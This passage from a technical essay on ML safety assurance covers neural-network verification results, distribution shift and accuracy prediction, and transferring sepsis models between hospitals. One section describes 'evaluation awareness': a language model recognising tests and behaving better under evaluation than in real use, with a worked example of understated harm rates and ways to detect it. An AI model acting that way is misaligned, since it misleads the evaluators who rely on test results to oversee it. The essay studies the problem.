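However, the proofs cover little of what a carmaker would need. The researchers verified only the small networks, which correctly classified 82% and 85% of the clear signs and fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They checked only 30 images per network, and all the sign images showed the same speed limit. They also modelled the haze as uniform, which is reasonable for a close-up of one sign, where everything is at the same distance, but not for a whole road, where distant objects fade first. Finally, ε is only a proxy for the density of the haze, so engineers would have to convert it into metres of visibility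 to compare it with an operational design domain.

### Which networks verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verification programs the same networks, properties and time limits. A program can decide a property by proving it or by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It works layer by layer, calculating lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over the whole set of allowed inputs. For example, if two inputs a and b can each range from 0.4 to 0.6, then 2a − b is between 0.2 and 0.8, and a ReLU unit will always pass it on. But a − b is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the unit could pass it on or output zero. If the final bounds are too loose to decide the property, the program splits such cases in two and repeats the calculation on each.

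The table shows how many properties it decided, as reported in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some test cases change from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

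| Network | Parameters | Numbers that can vary | Decided in 2025 | Decided in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
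| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

What a verifier can handle depends on more than the network's size. The verifier decided nearly every property of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five numbers could vary. It failed to decide more than a third of the properties of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, even though these were a thousandth of that size. This is encouraging for haze, where only one number varies, but these results don't include haze on a large network.

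The verifier found a counterexample to every traffic-sign robustness property it decided, and could not prove any of them. Yet two of the three classifiers were right on 95% and 96% of German test signs. The indoor classifiers did far better against camera movement, a disturbance that happens in practice, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Proofs are also starting to cover object detectors like the one in SMIRK, which had to be verified by testing. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a detector based on YOLOv2, an older relative of SMIRK's YOLOv5. For this benchmark, most of the network had been replaced with a much smaller one, and the images were only 52 × 52 pixels. Another benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise requests for medical advice or questions about whether they are human. Its proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters,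 but not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers for the classifier.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every value. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The pixel in the haze example changed by 102/255, far more than either network was trained to withstand.

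### Errors in the verifiers

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In 2025, one tool reported proving 190 of the 200 properties in an image benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19. Rounding causes some such disagreements. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. The 2026 organisers responded by checking every counterexample in one fixed software environment.

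That year α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, a count that includes missing counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed there. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

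Programs that certify robustness while a model is running can have similar faults. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certifiers could certify outputs that were not robust, and that attackers could exploit this. It also presents a replacement, with a proof that the program itself is correct. The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Until verifiers do, an assurance case that relies on one should include evidence about the verifier, or at least a second tool's answer.

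### Disturbances that arrive together

On a wet evening, rain, glare and a blurred lens may all affect the same camera image. Their combined effect on accuracy is not simply the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 in a model's score, and haze and blur each reduce this lead by 0.6. The model still classifies the image correctly with either disturbance alone, but fails when both are present. If many images are like this, haze and blur could each appear harmless in separate tests and still be dangerous together.

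Disturbances can also change each other's effect on the image. At level 0.5, white haze raises the pixel at 0.2 by 0.4, and the contrast formula lowers it by 0.2. Adding these changes would give 0.4, but applying the haze and then the contrast formula gives 0.7, and the opposite order gives 0.5. Haze lies between the sign and the camera, so it should normally come before effects inside the camera. A combination can even be milder than either disturbance alone, because haze at this level halves the difference between two pixels and the contrast formula doubles it again, unless a value reaches the cut-off.

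Engineers can separate the effects of two disturbances by testing the model on clear images, on images with each disturbance alone, and on images with both. Suppose accuracy is 98% on clear images, 93% in haze, 94% with blur and 80% with both. Haze alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and blur alone by 4, but together they lower it by 18, so the remaining 9 points come from the interaction. Engineers can rarely do this calculation with field data, because rain, for example, usually comes with dull light and few photographs show one without the other. They can instead add the disturbances to clear images, provided the resulting images are realistic.

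Testing combinations of disturbances soon requires an impractical number of tests. Fifteen disturbances at five levels need 75 tests one at a time, 2,625 in pairs and 56,875 in threes, without counting different orders. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) attempts a manageable selection of 69 image sets, including clean images, single disturbances and pairs applied in a stated order. SMIRK's team reduced the number of tests by making each one cover many pairs of conditions, such as a pedestrian's speed and starting position, which are always present together. This works less well for disturbances, because an image with all fifteen at once would be unrecognisable.

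*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the most informative combinations, those that reduce a model's performance as much as possible while keeping the input as close as possible to the original. It returns an approximate set of Pareto-optimal compromises between these two aims. This avoids wasting tests on unreadable images. But closeness to the original doesn't show how likely an image is on the road, since a badly degraded image may be common on winter evenings and a mildly altered one may never occur. For an assurance case, engineers should first use weather records and camera logs to list the disturbances that occur together in the operational design domain, and then search among those.

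## What test scores predict about performance elsewhere

DeepCert can test a sign classifier in haze because haze has a simple formula, but most differences between cities, or between this year's cameras and next year's, have no such formula. Researchers call a distribution shift natural if it arises in real, unmodified data, and synthetic if someone creates it by altering existing images. Engineers can rarely list the natural shifts in advance, so they would like to infer from existing test scores how a model will perform under them (ML06). Researchers have studied this mostly on photographs, because hundreds of trained image classifiers and several alternative test sets are freely available.

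### The same recipe, a lower score

Perhaps the mildest natural shift is a second test set made in the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made one for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, with similar upload dates. At least ten paid workers judged each image. The workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a category and selected those that belonged to it, following instructions close to the original ones. The researchers then chose ten images for each of the 1,000 categories, so that workers had selected the new images about as often as the originals, and removed mislabelled images by hand.

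Every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed.

| Model | Original images | New images | Rank among 65 models, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

The new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-152 this formula gives 66.7%, almost exactly the measured figure.

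Chance cannot explain the drop, because a sample of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about a point. The latest models gained 1.11 points on the new images for every point they gained on the old ones. If years of tuning against the same test images had caused overfitting, those models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

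"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested image classifiers on three new versions of the ImageNet test set. The first matched how often workers had selected the original images as examples of their category, the second used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the third used the ten most-selected images in each category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points on the first version and 3.2 on the second, and rose by 2.1 on the third. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of images, which is good evidence that the way images were selected affected the scores.

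Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select an image. An image that 60% of all workers would select has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. If the candidate pool contains many doubtful images, some will enter the test set by chance, and the new images will be harder than their recorded votes suggest. After they took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

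This reflects well on the models but makes their scores harder to trust, because a careful team tried to repeat a well-documented procedure and unknowingly produced a harder test. A limit such as SMIRK's 93% therefore means little unless the safety case also records how people chose the test images.

### Effective robustness

Because ordinary accuracy predicts so much, a high score on shifted data may show only that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, then

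effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve. They estimate β by fitting a line to models trained without any special robustness method.

Suppose model A scores 76% on the original ImageNet images and 66.2% on the new ones, while model B scores 82% and 71%. Recht's formula predicts 64.2% for A and 70.8% for B on the new images. Effective robustness, the actual score minus the predicted one, is therefore 2 points for A and 0.2 for B. Something besides general accuracy helps A on the new images, but a buyer deciding between the two models should still choose B, which scores higher on those images.

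For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when engineers apply a robustness method to a model. This change can be negative even when the resulting model is above the line. One of their tests uses short runs of video frames and scores each model on the frame it handles worst. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the line on this test, but among ResNet-50 models, such training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. It made the models more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate overall.

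The study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, partly to see whether models that resist synthetic changes also resist natural ones. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet.

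This weakness may be partly because there was little robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the best was only 2.1 points above the line. The result also depends on which natural shift is tested. On a collection of paintings, cartoons and toys, a model trained on heavily altered photographs was 11.2 points above the line, so training on synthetic changes can help with some natural shifts. But no single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

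A carmaker that has measured or proved a classifier's resistance to haze would still need separate evidence of how it performs on road signs in another country.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy might predict performance elsewhere better than robustness to synthetic changes does. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on ordinary and shifted data across more than 3,000 trained models, from pre-deep-learning methods such as nearest neighbours to vision transformers. It plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. This stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of one from 50% to 51%.

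On this scale, the models often fell along a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to those from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to those from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
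| The same, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the line. If such a line holds for a planned deployment, an engineer can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to perform best there too.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple account of how a line could arise. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty, and suppose that difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), then

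accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another. With σ = 1, raising the average difficulty by 0.5 lowers a 90% accuracy to 82% and a 70% accuracy to 57%, but never changes the models' ranking. This explanation holds only if accuracy on both test sets depends on the same single kind of skill.

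For models that read tissue slides, test scores at some hospitals do not reliably predict performance at another. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast-cancer metastases in slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital that differed mainly in staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The variation remained high when each model's scores were averaged over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it.

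### When the better score belongs to the worse model

A model with a higher test score can also perform worse elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model might learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Researchers call such an unreliable clue a spurious correlation. Suppose 95% of the training photographs follow the pattern. On similar photographs, a model that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time, and one that looks at the animal, imperfectly, is right 90% of the time. In a new collection where half of the animals stand on the "wrong" ground, the background model falls to 50% while the other stays at 90%.

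Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real-world data sets in which models that scored better on ordinary test data did worse on shifted data. In such cases, selecting models by ordinary validation scores will miss those that perform best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between ordinary and shifted scores. Both conditions are common in practice, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

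Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show an upward line because they lack the harmful kind of shift. In the cow example, if 92% of the photographs in a new collection followed the pattern, the background model would still lead by 92% to 90%. Ordinary accuracy would then appear to predict shifted accuracy, but this would be due more to the choice of photographs than to the models.

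A second explanation is that averages hide the failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets in which the line breaks down, and found some whose images had a recognisable theme. A search through thousands of images will find some awkward subsets by chance, but a recognisable theme gives engineers something to check on fresh data. SMIRK's construction worker was a subset of this kind, hidden by an acceptable overall miss rate.

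I don't think these papers refute Miller and colleagues, who reported the tissue-slide results themselves and never presented the line as universal. But the papers do make the line hard to use in a safety case. To confirm that it holds in a new setting, engineers need correct answers for data from that setting, and with those they can measure the accuracy directly.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

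Unlabelled data are much easier to get. A hospital can collect a thousand slides in a week but may wait months for pathologists to label them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use such data, based on how often two models give the same answer. Counting agreements requires no correct answers. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Take several neural networks trained for the same task and measure how often each pair agrees on familiar data.
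2. Measure how often each pair agrees on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. On the probit scale, fit a line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
4. Put each model's accuracy on familiar, labelled data into the equation of that line. The result is the estimate of its accuracy in the new setting.

For the satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A model that is right on 60% of the familiar images has a probit value of 0.253, so its predicted probit value is 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.12, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%.

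Step 4 relies on the strong assumption that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Baek and colleagues observed this repeatedly for neural networks, but not for other types of model, and could not fully explain it. They also found that where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either. Engineers can check agreement without labels, so if it does not follow a line, they have a useful warning that accuracy may not either.

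The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the method. The confidence method, for comparison, sets a threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy, then calculates the share of new images above that threshold.

| Shift | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement method | Error, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
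| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The refined version needs at least three models, which a hospital that bought one product doesn't have. The vendor can use copies of its model saved during a single training run. This approach gave an average error of 3.61 points on the rebuilt ImageNet.

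Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results in a broader comparison, *ODP-Bench*. They applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 models on 29 shifted data sets and scored how well each method ranked the models, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions, the kind of data that earlier papers had mostly used, but none was effective on photographs from new wildlife cameras. The agreement method scored 0.996 on the rebuilt ImageNet but −0.637 on the tissue slides, where following its ranking would have been worse than choosing a model at random.

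The three data sets with strong spurious correlations were among the hardest, and at most one method was effective on each. On one of them, which tests chest X-ray models on women who are ill, the agreement method scored −0.530. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. In a set of celebrity photographs, for example, models that have learned to associate blond hair with women are confidently wrong about blond men. Agreement fails here, as the ensemble check does, because all the models may share the mistake.

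For an assurance case, I would treat a poor agreement line or a low estimate as a good reason to pay for labels before deployment, but I would not skip the labels because an estimate is high.

### Performance by situation

Even with labels, engineers must decide how to average the results. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as a clear day or a foggy dawn, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The evidence is meant to come from operation, for example a model running in shadow mode, where it processes live data but controls nothing.

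In each situation, the method counts r successes and s failures. With its standard settings, the estimated success rate and the uncertainty are

estimate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The extra numbers act like one success and one failure observed in advance. They keep a situation with only one observation from getting an estimate of 0% or 100%, and they matter less as data accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence by probability. A failure that occurred in fog with probability 0.8 and in clear weather with probability 0.2 adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count. The method then combines the estimates into an overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

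In a simulation with known failure rates, the estimates converged on the right values. Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on road images from BDD100K, a public driving data set with labels for weather and time of day. For pedestrians, they found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
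| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is precise but nearly useless to anyone who drives on foggy mornings. The figure for those mornings is rough. If the 22 pedestrians are independent cases, the true recall is probably between 10% and 44%. Several may have been in the same photograph, which would widen the range. Herd and colleagues use this situation as an example of recall that appears adequate but needs more testing. The detector does need more testing, but its recall doesn't appear adequate, because it missed 17 of the 22 pedestrians.

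The small counts also make the method sensitive to wrong weather labels. If 1% of the clear-day evidence ended up in the foggy-dawn count, the estimate there would rise from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues tested errors of this kind and found that the estimates rose, and they write that the uncertainty rises too. By their formula, however, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 for the situation that receives the extra evidence, making the inflated estimate seem more certain. Engineers should also read the two columns together because a situation with no data gets an estimate of 50%, twice that of the foggy dawn.

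Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real field data. The evidence comes from an ordinary validation set in which people had already labelled every pedestrian. Data from a car in shadow mode has no such labels, so a missed pedestrian goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a human reviewer finds them. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have few observations or none. The method also treats performance within a situation as constant, so it gives old evidence full weight even after conditions have changed.

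Still, unlike a pooled score, the breakdown lets engineers either exclude foggy dawns from the ODD or collect more images of them.

### Drawing the ODD from recorded data

CUBICS starts from an ODD that somebody has already written. For complex systems, experts may be unable to list every combination of conditions, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct the ODD from recordings instead. Each recorded state, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed at one moment, becomes the centre of a small bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. If α_i(x) is the value of the i-th function at a new state x, the combined value is

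α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded states contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at x, then α(x) = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A state x belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if α(x) reaches a threshold. Engineers set this threshold so that the ODD excludes at most a chosen share of held-out recordings. They can also add states known to lie outside the ODD, and the method then shrinks nearby functions until α is low at each of those states.

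Tests of the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known operational design domains (ODDs) used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. With thresholds meant to exclude 10% of recordings, more than 99% of the test states the method accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the states inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either. A simpler approach, which draws the tightest convex shape around the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the states in a deliberately excluded region. The new method accepted 4% of them, and 0.6% when given examples from that region.

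Wrongly rejecting an unfamiliar state is safer than wrongly accepting one if a fallback exists, but pilots would not welcome a system that withdrew from half of its legitimate range. More fundamentally, the boundary is based on where data are plentiful rather than where operation is safe, so if the recordings include dangerous flying, the ODD includes those dangerous states. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. They have not tested the method when conditions change between development and use. The method can complement estimates like those of CUBICS, because engineers can use a low α to identify states where any estimate is based on little data.

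### Tests that a language model can recognise

All of these methods rely on the assumption that testing a model doesn't change how it behaves. An image classifier gives the same answer to a photograph whether an engineer or a car supplies it. A language model also behaves the same way on average when it receives the same text, but test material often differs from real use. An invented scenario may be too tidy, or may put an obvious temptation in the middle of a routine task. A model can detect these signs and change its behavior in response. Researchers call the ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

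Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluators will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use is 5%. Running more tests would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 0.7%, so the model looks about twice as safe even though its rate in use is still 5%.

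Evaluators can check whether a model recognises tests in three ways. They can show it a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and score how well it separates them, for instance by the area under the ROC curve. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when prompted to, but it may not do so unprompted. Evaluators can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Or they can find the internal activity that accompanies recognition, suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. This third method comes closest to measuring how recognition affects the test score, provided the suppression doesn't disturb anything else.

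This problem resembles image shift in one important respect: in both cases, engineers measure a model on one distribution and use it on another, and a feature they did not mean to test affects the result. A model can score better because it recognises more tests, much as an image classifier can identify cows by the grass around them.

The comparison fails when engineers try to fix the test. They can photograph cows on sand and add the pictures to the test set, but they cannot add examples of real use in the same way. The feature that matters is whether the material looks like a test, and a new scenario written for the purpose may have the same signs as the old ones. The direction of the error also differs. A change of hospital has no particular tendency to make the test score too high, whereas a model trained to do well under evaluation may have learned to behave better during tests than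 in real use.

Replaying real tasks, with private details removed, avoids many of the signs that a model is being tested and works reasonably well for common requests. An agent that takes many steps is harder to test this way because its environment has to respond to each action, and once the agent departs from the recording, those responses are artificial. For rare and dangerous requests there may be no recording, so evaluators have to invent a scenario and then check whether the model treated it as real.

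## Moving a sepsis model to another hospital: when are two settings similar?

A hospital choosing a sepsis alarm usually has to rely on results from other hospitals. Those results are useful only if the other hospitals resemble it in the ways that matter to the model, and nobody has a settled method for checking this. Ashmore and colleagues list the problem as ML07, identifying similarity in operational contexts, and note that a meaningful measure of similarity is hard to define for data with many variables. Sepsis models are a good example because researchers have moved several between hospitals and published the results.

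### What a hospital can reuse

The simplest form of transfer learning is to copy the whole model, parameters included, and connect it to the new hospital's records. Engineers can also keep part of a model, such as the early layers of an image network, and train the rest. In a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, they can keep some of the trees. Even when two settings differ considerably, starting from the old parameters may shorten training.

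Engineers may be able to reuse the evidence about a model as well as the model itself. Ashmore and colleagues compare this to reusing software components, and say the assumptions behind the evidence must hold in both settings. For a sepsis alarm, these assumptions include how common sepsis is, how often nurses take measurements and how the hospital defines sepsis.

When a hospital reuses a sepsis model from elsewhere, the existing evidence for the model may not fully apply. If the hospital copies the model unchanged, the evidence is about that exact model but comes from other patients, and any hidden fault is copied too. Retraining fits the model to the hospital's own patients, but nobody has tested the retrained model yet.

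### From Duke to Summa Health

Duke University's hospital developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, built it from 42,979 admissions, using 86 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. On admissions not used for training, its area under the ROC curve was 0.88 for predicting sepsis within the next four hours. With a limit of three alarms an hour, the model detected 10.5 of the 17.9 daily cases early, so about one alarm in seven was correct.

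The team planned to use the model in Duke's emergency department, where most patients go home without being admitted, so they tested it on 39,786 later emergency visits. Sepsis occurred in 6.4% of these visits, compared with 19.0% of the admissions, and the area under the ROC curve rose. Bedoya and colleagues attribute the rise to the many low-risk patients. The model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below a septic patient, so adding such patients raises the area without making the model better at hard cases.

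Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, then tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, on 205,005 encounters from 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021. Across four emergency departments, the area under the ROC curve was 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alerts over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.177 to 0.252. The model therefore ranked patients very well, but on this average about 75% to 82% of its alerts were false.

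Bedoya and colleagues had expected each new setting to need retraining and possibly a new model. Valan and colleagues instead report that the existing model was portable, with little variation between sites. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* concludes from this that other hospitals could adopt it with minimal adaptation. They would still have to match each input variable to their own records, and the review describes how changing the alert threshold at Summa involved a trade-off between missed cases and alert fatigue.

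The result is encouraging for reuse, but it doesn't show that the model works better at Summa than at Duke, because the 0.88 came from admitted patients and the Summa figures came from emergency departments. Summa's patients (average age 50, 55% female) closely resemble Duke's emergency patients (50 and 54%) in age and sex. Duke's emergency patients differ more from its admitted patients (56 and 53%), so two departments of one hospital can be less alike than two hospitals. Five of the model's inventors also co-wrote the Summa study, which used past records. The review says that prospective studies are still needed to show whether patients benefit.

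### Moves that went less well

The performance of the first Epic model, which Wong and colleagues (2021) tested at Michigan, also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters in nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because a very sick patient without sepsis looks much like one with it. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, but those hospitals have the fewest cases to catch. The study can't separate the three factors well, because it covers only nine hospitals and a large cancer centre is likely to have all three.

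A move from the United States to Germany was harder still. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a network trained on American intensive-care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin, without retraining. The area under the curve fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Two details complicate the comparison. The Berlin records had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics, which changed the definition of sepsis along with the hospital. The network also used missing measurements as an input. Whether a test is missing depends on how sick the patient seems, but also on local habits, which may not carry over.

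*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a vendor's pediatric sepsis model that two emergency departments had tailored to their own use. The model performed worse than the vendor had reported. Part of the drop may come from the stricter evaluation, which accounted for the actual threshold and timing of the alerts.

Even so, care improved somewhat after the alarm went live. The average time to a first dose of intravenous fluid fell by 16.7 minutes, and the time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 45 of 741 septic children (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), but chance could explain the difference. A before-and-after study can't rule out that other changes in the departments caused these improvements, but it shows that a model can fall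 short of its advertised accuracy and still be worth having.

### One product in four health systems

All four health systems in the validation by Wong and colleagues (2026) had tuned Epic's second model on their own past patients before switching it on.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | one specialist referral centre | one specialist referral centre | six academic and community hospitals | one safety-net hospital |
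| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

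The row of thresholds is the most useful to a buyer. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases. Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch 60%, so a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer cases there. A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another's alert threshold, even for the same product.

Even with local tuning, the area under the curve was still lowest where sepsis was most common, at the two referral centres. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. Nobody ran an untuned copy for comparison, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. The second model did better than the first, but the two also differ in their algorithm and in the definition of sepsis they were trained on, so the improvement can't be credited to tuning alone.

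A model's measured performance can also depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested the second model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. The area under the curve was 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the federal surveillance definition. The patients and scores were the same each time, but the results varied almost as much as they did between the four health systems. Sepsis Watch was trained on criteria close to the quality-reporting definition, so a buyer shouldn't compare its results directly with Epic's Sepsis-3 figures.

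### What prevalence does by itself

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, depends on how common sepsis is:

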